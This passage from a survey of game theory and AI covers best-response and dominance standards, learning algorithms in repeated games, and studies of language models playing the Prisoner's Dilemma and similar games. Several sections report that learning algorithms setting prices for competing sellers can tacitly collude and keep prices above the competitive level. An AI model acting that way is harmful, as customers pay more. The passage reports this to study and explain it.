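A defender of the best-response standard can reply that these results show only that players have limits. A sum can be too long for anyone to finish and still have a correct answer. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a similar distinction that the mathematician I. J. Good drew between perfect rationality and a second type, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

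The reply is convincing when a best response exists but takes too long to find. Players can still use the standard to compare imperfect responses and try to approximate the best one. Approximation can make sense even when there is no best response. Dargaj and Simonsen describe an opponent that rewards patience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects until the player first defects, in some round *t*. After that, it cooperates except in every (*t* + 1)th round. A player who waits until round 9 to defect can average 2.8, and one who waits until round 99 can average 2.98, but one who waits forever gets 0. Any finite wait can be improved by a longer one, so every player fails the standard, even though a player who averages 2.98 could gain very little by waiting longer.

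The reply is less useful against Knoblauch's kind of opponent. In the version set out above, every program averages at most 1, and a program that always defects achieves that. This program does not best-respond, but no other program could do better. A fairer standard is *bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An agent meets it if its program is the best one that its hardware could run. This leaves the designer to find that program, which is often harder than solving the original problem.

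In another case, the standard seems inconsistent as well as unattainable. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that can take 1/2 for certain or choose a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and can work out what it will do. If it is going to take the 1/2, the second option is worth 1, so it should choose that instead. If it is going to choose the second option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 1/2. Neither choice is best given a correct belief about what the agent will choose, and more computing power would not help. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions learns to take the 1/2, which is the most it can get.

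## Do learning algorithms give up dominated strategies?

A learning algorithm can give up a dominated strategy without reasoning about dominance. An algorithm that shifts towards whatever earns more should eventually drop a strategy that always earns less than another. This usually happens when the algorithm compares the two strategies against the same moves by the opponent. An algorithm with data only on what its own actions earned may compare them against different moves, and can then keep choosing a dominated strategy for a very long time.

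### Why dominated strategies usually disappear

Replicator dynamics, a model that began in biology, describes a large population in which each member plays one strategy against the others. A strategy's share *x* of the population changes at a rate of *x* times the difference between its payoff and the population's average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share *x* cooperates, cooperators earn 2*x* and defectors earn 1 + 2*x*. Defectors always earn 1 more, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in each unit of time.

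Multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, does much the same for a single player. It keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by *e* to the power of η times the payoff that the action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. The learning rate η determines how fast the weights change. If η is 0.1, ten rounds have the same effect as one unit of time in replicator dynamics. Starting from 90% cooperation, both processes run as follows:

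| Time (replicator dynamics) | Rounds (multiplicative weights) | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 55% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 40 | 14% | 1.14 |
| 6 | 60 | 2% | 1.02 |

Multiplicative weights is one of a family of *no-regret* algorithms. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting whatever the opponent does, so regret equals the number of times the player cooperated. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends towards zero, so the share of rounds in which it cooperates must do so too.

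Regret does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. A player that always cooperates with tit for tat has a regret of 1 per round, even though it would have earned less by always defecting.

With more than two actions, low regret does not even rule out strictly dominated ones. Suppose an opponent alternates between Left and Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Waste** | 1 | 1 |
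| **Safe** | 2 | 2 |
| **Risky** | 0 | 5 |

Safe strictly dominates Waste. But a player who picks Waste against Left and Risky against Right averages 3, while the best single action, Risky, averages 2.5. So the player has no regret, even though it chooses a strictly dominated action half the time. A stricter measure, *internal regret*, is what the player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. It detects the mistake here, because replacing Waste with Safe gains 1 each time.

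In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that two sellers using algorithms with low ordinary regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices if customers have to buy from one of them. They also identify a large class of algorithms, called *domination-avoiding*, that cannot do this. These algorithms almost never pick an action that some other action has beaten in nearly every round so far. The class includes multiplicative weights and every algorithm with low internal regret. If all the players use such algorithms, they almost stop choosing actions that are removed by iterated elimination of actions dominated by a pure strategy.

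### When dominated strategies survive

Replicator dynamics cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using. Many other evolutionary models can, and in 2011 Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved that dominated strategies survive in some games under any dynamics with four properties:

- **Innovation:** if nobody is using a best response to the current population, some members start to use it.
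- **Continuity:** small changes in the payoffs or the population change the dynamics only slightly.
- **Nash stationarity:** the population stops changing exactly when it reaches a Nash equilibrium.
- **Positive correlation:** strategies that earn more tend to grow faster.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) explain in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that innovation and continuity together favour rare strategies. A rare strategy that is almost the best can grow faster, relative to its numbers, than a common one that is slightly better. Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof uses a "feeble twin", a copy of another strategy that always earns slightly less than the original. In their game the population keeps cycling, and whenever the twin becomes rare, the advantage of being rare can bring it back.

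A strictly dominated strategy can survive only if the population keeps cycling, because a population that settled would be at a Nash equilibrium, which contains no strictly dominated strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two strategies, and defecting always earns more, so cooperation still dies out under these dynamics.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can also survive when players only imitate each other. In the standard model, a player reconsidering their strategy looks at one other player, chosen at random. If the player instead looks at several and favors the rarer strategies among them, a dominated strategy can survive even in a game with only two strategies. They also cite work in which copying the majority instead lets cooperation survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

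Algorithms that are certain to drop dominated strategies eventually may still take an impractically long time. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, study a game they call "diamond in the rough". With three actions and a penalty of 27, it looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −27 | 1, −27 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −27 |
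| **Row 3** | −27, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Row 2 strictly dominates Row 1. Once Row 1 is removed, Column 2 dominates Column 1, then Row 3 dominates Row 2, and then Column 3 dominates Column 2. The only remaining outcome gives both players 3, the most either can get.

Learning algorithms can easily eliminate the first dominated strategies, but it is very hard for them to complete the whole sequence of eliminations. For a version of the game with *K* actions and a large enough penalty, Wu and colleagues study a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. They prove that, with probability at least 1/4, one of the players gives the equilibrium action zero probability for the first 3 to the power *K* − 2 rounds. With 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds.

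The delay occurs because the algorithms keep counting old results. An action builds up a high score while the opponent still plays the move that makes it profitable. Once the opponent drops that move, bringing the score down takes a number of extra rounds proportional to the time already spent, so each elimination multiplies the total number of rounds. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm that gradually discounts old results, and *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) presents a faster one.

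### How Q-learners come to cooperate

Multiplicative weights, as described above, requires the payoff that each action would have earned. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, requires only the payoff it received. In its simplest form, it keeps one estimate, or Q-value, for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. It then moves the Q-value of the action it took part of the way towards the result and leaves the other Q-values unchanged. This version does not store previous moves, so it cannot play tit for tat or any other strategy of reward and punishment.

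Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, nevertheless found that two such algorithms often cooperate most of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, and Q-values that estimate a single round's payoff, the process is:

1. Both algorithms rate cooperating higher. They mostly cooperate, so their Q-values for cooperating stay near 2.
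2. Occasionally one of them defects at random and gets 3. Its Q-value for defecting creeps up until it overtakes the one for cooperating.
3. That algorithm starts to defect. The other now gets 0 whenever it cooperates, so it soon defects too.
4. Both now get 1. They are defecting in almost every round, so their Q-values for defecting fall quickly.
5. They rarely cooperate, so their Q-values for cooperating hardly move. These still largely reflect the period when both cooperated.
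6. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time, before they have learned how badly it does against a defector.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The algorithms explore independently, but their payoffs depend on both players' moves, so their estimates rise and fall together.

The coupling depends on how much the algorithms explore. Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the limit in which each update is tiny, and assume that both algorithms start with the same estimates. For the payoffs used here, both learn to defect if ε is above 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. Below that, they can sustain cooperation, depending on their initial estimates. Researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the formulas imply that algorithms in the cooperative state prefer cooperating about 94% of the time and earn about 1.89 per round, compared with about 1.05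 if they settled on defecting.

Coupling also requires the algorithms to learn faster about the action they favour than about the other one. Suppose each algorithm updated both Q-values every round, using what the unchosen action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. Defecting would then earn 1 more than cooperating each time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms learn to play the dominant strategy if they update all their actions at the same rate.

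It is less clear how long the cooperation lasts. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that in the limit as exploration becomes very rare, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the algorithms end up cooperating or defecting. By contrast, Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that only the Nash equilibrium is stable in the long run for a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the learning rate is fixed and exploration continues. But their simulations show that the time needed to reach it grows faster than exponentially as the algorithms give more weight to future payoffs. The algorithms could therefore keep cooperating for longer than anyone would use them in practice.

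Q-learners that remember the previous round can cooperate for a more familiar reason. Nisan and Zerah describe a well-known 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which such algorithms set prices for two competing sellers and typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available from colluding. Such an algorithm can learn that a price cut raises profit now but lowers it later. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners of this type can also learn to cooperate when they play each other. Neither result conflicts with dominance, because cooperating can be a best response in a repeated game if the opponent reacts to it.

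### A mistake that pays

The memoryless Q-learners make a mistake about the single round. In the cooperative state, they value both actions at about 1.89, although defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move by the opponent. They make this mistake because they average each action's payoff over different rounds. When ε is 0.1, the opponent cooperates in about 95% of the rounds in which the algorithm cooperates, but in only about 45% of those in which it defects.

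An evidential reasoner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at exactly that difference of 1/2. The Q-values correctly estimate what the algorithm earns in the rounds when it takes each action, and these are the quantities an evidential reasoner compares. But they are wrong about what the algorithm would gain by switching actions in a given round, because the correlation comes from the algorithms' shared history and defecting now would not change the opponent's current move.

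Yet a player who chose this algorithm would have done well. If one player replaced it with a program that always defects, the other player's algorithm would learn to defect too, and the first player's payoff would fall from 1.89 to about 1.1. This doesn't show that the Q-learner is a best response, because a program that anticipated how the other one learns might do better. But the algorithm's error about single rounds raises both players' payoffs, since each would get about 1.05 if both algorithms updated all their Q-values correctly.

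So the cooperation violates the dominance standard when applied round by round, but it earns the algorithms good payoffs. This success is partly luck, because the algorithms did not cooperate in order to influence each other. It can also harm other people. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the same mechanism can keep two sellers' prices above the competitive level, so their customers pay more.

### Learning what the opponent will do

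A player can also learn about its opponent, not just its own actions, and best-respond to what it has learned. Suppose each player in an infinitely repeated game starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current belief about the rest of the game. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if the initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

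The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. Suppose Bob always defects. Ann initially gives that strategy a probability of 1%, and gives 99% to the possibility that he tosses a coin each round. Each defection doubles the odds that he always defects, so after ten defections she gives that strategy a probability of 91%. If she had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero however many times he defected.

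John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that this condition is hard to combine with optimal play. Kang (2026) explains in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that the two requirements often contradict each other if players have to predict and respond well after every possible history, including those that never occur.

Suppose, for example, that each player in matching pennies believes the other is repeating some fixed pattern of heads and tails, works out which one, and plays the best reply. Then each is learning and responding, a strategy the other never considered. Adding that strategy to the possibilities each player considers doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason as with the embedded agents described earlier. An exact best response may not even be computable.

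Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that players can avoid Nachbar's contradiction in many games if they need to predict and respond well only along the path the game actually takes. The exceptions are games such as matching pennies, where every player suffers from being predictable. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not an exception, because a player whose opponent knows it will defect still gets 1, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on it.

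### "Reasonably reasoning" agents

Kang extends this line of work to language models. Models choose their words partly at random, so Kang does not assume that they always play exact best responses. A "reasonably reasoning" agent has to meet two weaker conditions:

- **Bayesian updating.** The agent starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule.
- **Eventual best response.** Along the path that the game actually takes, the agent's plan for the rest of the game eventually comes, and stays, within any chosen margin of the best plan given its beliefs.

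Kang proves that if all the players meet these conditions and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play will, with probability 1, eventually come as close as we like to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem excludes the same games as Norman's result, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach. For example, in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, permanent defection and cooperation backed by the threat of punishment are both equilibria.

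An agent can meet the second condition by drawing one possible strategy for the opponent at random, with probabilities given by its beliefs, and playing a best response to it. Kang proves that the expected loss, as a share of the range of payoffs, is at most the chance that two such draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, that chance is 18%. The loss disappears if the agent draws from a finite list that includes the opponent's true strategy and the opponent's play eventually rules out any alternatives that would call for a different response.

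To test the theory, Kang had two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. Kang ran each game 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200. In the first of three tests, any equilibrium action counted as a success. In the other two, Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told each copy to expect its opponent to follow it. Only play that matched that strategy counted as a success. In the third test, Kang also hid the payoffs, so the copies had to learn them from noisy results.

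| Procedure | Any equilibrium | Cooperative strategy | Cooperative strategy, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an action directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guess the opponent's strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first test was easy to pass because both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted as passing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other two tests show how much planning ahead matters. A player who considers only the next move has no reason to cooperate, because defecting always earns more in that round.

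But the success of the third procedure is weak evidence that language models are reasonably reasoning agents on their own. In that procedure, the model only picks the opponent's likely strategy from a short list. A simulation then tries possible replies and selects the best. Kang also designed the lists so that the opponent's moves would expose wrong guesses. The experiment therefore shows that a model does well when a procedure supplies most of what the theorem assumes. Without that help, the same model did not follow the cooperative strategy even when the prompt recommended it.

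### When best-responding leads to cooperation

In the experiment described earlier, Weis and colleagues trained small agents against a mix of other learners and opponents that followed fixed rules, and the learners came to cooperate with each other. To find out why, they also trained agents on each part of the process separately.

The researchers first trained an agent only against opponents that followed fixed rules. Each rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent learned to identify its opponent's rule and switch to a best response within a single game.

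They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, and two such extorters became more cooperative when trained against each other.

Without the fixed-rule opponents, agents trained only against another learner and ended up defecting, because they had no need to learn how to adapt to different opponents during a game.

The memoryless Q-learners cooperated because they misjudged what defecting would earn. Weis and colleagues' agents came to cooperate for almost the opposite reason. They had become good at best-responding, which let an opponent influence them through its own moves.

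## Do language models choose dominated strategies?

Recent language models almost never choose a strictly dominated option when researchers give them a one-shot dilemma and tell them to maximise their own points. Older models often do, and their choices can depend on whether the options are named "cooperate" and "defect". Some recent models cooperate in the last round of a repeated game, where defecting is dominant.

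### How researchers run the test

Researchers usually describe the payoff table to the model in words. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives an example in which the model has to pick Option J or Option F. Both players get 3 points if both pick J and 1 point if both pick F. If only one picks J, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which J means cooperating, though the model isn't told this. The researcher then counts how often the model picks J.

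How to interpret the count of dominated choices depends on the rest of the prompt. An instruction to maximise its own points specifies what the model should treat as its payoffs. Without one, a model that picks J may be giving weight to the other player's points. Cooperating can also be a best response in a repeated game, so dominated choices can be counted reliably only in one-shot games and in final rounds that the prompt announces. The prompt should also not hint that the players think alike, because Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices are correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

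Early studies found that language models often cooperated. According to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported human-like cooperation in a GPT model, and Nicolò Fontana and colleagues found that Llama and GPT models cooperated more than people typically do. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did particularly well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

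### One-shot dilemmas

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the action names with neutral tags. Models could submit probabilities instead of a single action, because they randomise poorly on their own. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself, three times in each combination.

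The four games do not all test strict dominance:

| Game | Cooperative choice | Is it strictly dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here | Cooperate | Yes |
| Public goods, three players | Put a point into a shared pool | Yes, because the contributor gets only half a point back |
| Trust | Investor invests, partner shares the returns | Only for the partner |
| Traveler's Dilemma, claims from 2 to 5 | Claim 5 | Yes, but only by a mixture |

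In the trust game, investing yields 10 if the partner shares and 0 if not, while holding back yields 6 or 4. An investor who expects the partner to share should therefore invest. But the partner always gets twice as much by keeping the returns as by sharing them, so an investor who expects a rational partner should hold back.

The five more recent models nearly always chose the defecting action in all four games, and in most cases did so every time. Previous studies had found that models with built-in reasoning cooperate less, but here the two recent models without it also defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models on text from reasoning models. Familiarity could explain some of the defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is common in training data. It is a weaker explanation for the Traveler's Dilemma and this version of the trust game, because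 as far as Tewolde and colleagues know, nobody had tried either on AI agents before.

GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point instead of contributing it about 80% of the time. Its average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.72, although always defecting would have guaranteed at least 1. In some answers, it correctly identified the dominant action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses nothing by being predictable, unlike a player in matching pennies. Kindness probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's cooperation, because it never appealed to trust or the players' joint welfare in its written reasoning in these games.

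### When cooperating pays

Tewolde and colleagues also ran the games with changes that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. On their combined scale, the payoff is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Change to the game | Average over the four games | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.10 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 1.77 |
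| New partners, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| The same, plus the records of those partners' past partners | 0.23 | 1.36 |
| A mediator who can play for both | 0.70 | 1.83 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.84 |

In the repeated game, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the payoffs used here give a player who always cooperates an expected total of 10 points, and one who always defects 7.

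The mediator announces its plan in advance, and each player can delegate its decision to the mediator. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating earns 2 against another delegator, where defecting would earn 1. Against anyone else, it earns the same as defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, as CliqueBot did in the earlier table of four programs.

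A contract can make cooperating strictly dominant. For example, if each cooperator collects 2 points from the other player, a cooperator always ends up with 2 and a defector with 1. The models had to write and vote on the contracts themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed would have made cooperating at least weakly dominant.

These results show that the recent models were not simply defecting out of habit. Most of their written reasoning still appealed to maximising their own payoff, but cooperating was now often the way to do that. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population of users who gradually switch to whichever model earns most. The combined score rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 in the unchanged games.

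Reputation was least effective, and the models did not respond to it as the incentives would suggest. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, even though a good reputation is then worth less.

### Why one study found rates from 1.5% to 71.5%

Affonso's results look very different from CoopEval's. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of models cannot explain the conflict, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear in both studies. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 70%, but both almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games. The names of the options cannot explain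 the conflict either, because both studies used neutral names.

The headline rates measure more than dominated choices because they pool ten games, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, in which the better choice depends on what everyone else does. The models with the lowest and highest rates also faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed programs, including tit for tat and others that reward cooperation. Among the 16 models that faced the same opponents, rates still ranged from 1.5% to at least 56.8%, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash.

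Repetition explains much of the cooperation. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt specified this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and at least 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round either. These models cooperated while doing so could influence the opponent and stopped when it no longer could. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the Pro models' last-round behavior suggests that this rise reflects better play in repeated games rather than a growing tendency to choose dominated options.

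Repetition does not explain the behaviour of the larger Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time in the first round and about 57% of the time in the last. People in similar experiments usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction (reasoning back from the end of the game). The second explanation doesn't work for the final round, where defecting requires no backward induction, only the same two comparisons as in a one-shot game.

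*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Against partners who played generously, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in only some conditions.

The stated goal may explain differences between the two studies' results that repetition does not. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, while Affonso's prompts contained only the rules, the history and a request for a choice. But players in a final round also have a history with each other, unlike players in a one-shot game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so it may have been reciprocating in the last round. To separate these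 explanations, a researcher would have to give the same model the same one-shot game with and without the instruction to maximise points. Affonso planned to vary the stated goals but did not do so at scale.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told four older open models that they were rational agents whose goal was to maximise their own payoff, but three of them still cooperated in every round.

### The words "cooperate" and "defect"

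Four models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, each played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. When the models had to answer with a single word, Llama-3-8B, the smallest, almost always defected, while the other three always cooperated.

Cooperating in a 50-round game isn't necessarily a mistake, and the larger models did not cooperate blindly. When they played Llama-3-8B, they too ended up defecting. The more revealing result is how much their play changed when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the wording of the game but not its structure:

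| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement about equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Described as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, every payoff doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

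These are the rates at which one of the two players cooperated. For the three larger models, only the names of the options made a big difference. A player working from the payoffs would have no reason to respond to those names. With neutral names, the models' play became a mixture of the two options that varied from run to run, rather than consistent defection.

Llama-3-8B looked like the most rational of the four models when the prompt named the game, but it stopped defecting reliably when the name was removed. Its apparent success seems to have come from recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than comparing payoffs. Testing only the named version would have led to the wrong conclusion about all four models.

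The larger models defected more when they reasoned aloud. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report how far play was from equilibrium. If both copies of a model cooperated equally often, their figures imply cooperation rates of about 0% for Llama-3-70B, 22% for Qwen2.5-32B and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rates were higher and varied widely between runs when the prompt instead offered the models a chance to reason without the opponent seeing.

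The researchers then generated 48 games at random and gave the options neutral names. Six were dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In those six, the three larger models' cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%, and Qwen2.5-72B, the best of them, chose the dominant action about 90% of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one dilemma and almost never in four others.

*More at Stake* (2026) examines how the size of the payoffs and the language the prompt is written in affect play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither should matter to a player looking for dominated options, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number or translating the rules leaves the same option dominated.

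### What happens inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the source of this effect inside the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers, and the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next word. The researchers applied the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers. This technique, called the *logit lens*, roughly shows which answer the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

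Readings from the first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% at the second-to-last layer and dropped to 39% at the last. It also peaked late in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, at 97% in both, but fell only to 82% and 59% by the last layer. When the options were "Circle" and "Square", Llama-3-8B's probability for the cooperative option had no late rise and ended at 15%.

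The late rise was even stronger in Llama-3-8B before it was trained to follow instructions. The tendency towards "Cooperate" therefore seems to come from ordinary text, where the word mostly has good associations, rather than from later training to be helpful. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

The researchers did test whether they could control the choice. By comparing Llama-3-8B's internal numbers on contrasting prompts, they found a pattern of increases and decreases associated with cooperation. They set the strength of this pattern at a single layer, just before the model answered. Changing the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 0% to 93%, and the model still wrote fluently. This is better evidence than the logit lens because it shows that changing the numbers changes the choice. But repeating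 the search with fresh prompts produced an almost unrelated pattern, which could raise the probability to only about 51%.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a circuit triggered by words, rather than a lack of competence, keeps these models from playing the equilibrium. The evidence that the circuit has this effect is good, at least for the named game. But their results in random games, which removed the words, do not fit the claim that the models are competent. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

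They also argue that the final readings match how the models play when they write out their reasoning. But Llama-3-70B had the highest reading for "Cooperate" and defected in almost every round when it reasoned. The readings are taken before the model writes any reasoning, so they may be poor predictors of what it chooses afterwards.

The researchers tested their control over the choice only in Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four models and the one that already defected in the named game. All four date from 2024 and are much weaker than the recent models in CoopEval. It is unknown whether current models contain anything similar.

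### A game in which kindness and self-interest agree

A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have misread the payoffs, or it may care about the other player. De Melo and colleagues separated these explanations with a *harmony game*, in which the cooperative option is also the dominant one. They presented it as a choice between two investments, Project Green and Project Blue:

| | Other chooses Green | Other chooses Blue |
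|---|---|---|
| **Choose Green** | 8, 8 | 7, 7 |
| **Choose Blue** | 7, 7 | 3, 3 |

A player who chooses Green gets 8 instead of 7 if the other player chooses Green, and 7 instead of 3 if the other chooses Blue. Choosing Green also raises the other player's payoff by the same amounts, so a selfish player and a kind one should both choose it. Even a player who only wants to score higher than the other gains nothing from Blue, because the two payoffs are always equal.

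Three older models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, chose Green only about 60% of the time on average. Before the main experiment, they had answered every quiz question about the rules correctly. Their choices depended on the partner's reputation, past moves and even facial expression, none of which affects which option is better in a single round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once explained that it picked Blue to guarantee at least 7 points, although Blue gives 3 if the partner also picks it. GPT-4o called Blue "likely safer" after a round in which both players had chosen it.

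Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 chose Green in every round, though de Melo and colleagues ran each model only once in each of 18 conditions. In one run, GPT-5.2 wrote that Green "strictly dominates" Blue and gave the correct payoffs.

The one possible reason to choose Blue in this repeated game is to punish a partner who keeps choosing it, in the hope that the partner will switch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this once, at low reasoning effort. That was the only time any of the three newer models chose Blue, even with reduced effort. The older models' explanations mostly describe matching the partner or playing safe, so punishment does not account for their failures.

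Built-in reasoning was not enough to make a model choose Green every time. None of six open models did so, and at least two of them were reasoning models. The newer closed models also differ from the older ones in size and training, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning caused the difference in their results.

A model that always cooperates out of habit would pass the harmony game without understanding it, so a tester also needs the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three newer models' choices clearly depended on the payoffs. With partners who tried to exploit them, they cooperated in only 18% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma but always chose Green, the cooperative option, in the harmony game.

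GPT-4o chose dominated options both when cooperating was kind and when cooperating required no sacrifice, so error is the better explanation for its cooperation in CoopEval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but made no mistakes in the harmony game at its normal settings, so misunderstanding the payoff table is an unlikely reason for its cooperation.

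## Do language models best-respond to their own beliefs?

Most language models can find the best reply when a researcher tells them what the opponent will do. They are less reliable at acting on their own inferences about an opponent. In one experiment, three open models would have earned more in about 95% of games by best-responding to the beliefs that researchers decoded from their internal states. A newer model did much better in the simplest games, but fell short more often when it had a third action.

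A model can play an equilibrium strategy and still fail this test, because it may expect its opponent to depart from the equilibrium.

### How to measure a failure

The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, shows how costly an equilibrium strategy can be. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each gets what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets another 20. The best reply to any request above 11 is therefore to ask for one less, and the best reply to 11 is 20, so no pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random from 15 to 20, and each picks 15 a quarter of the time.

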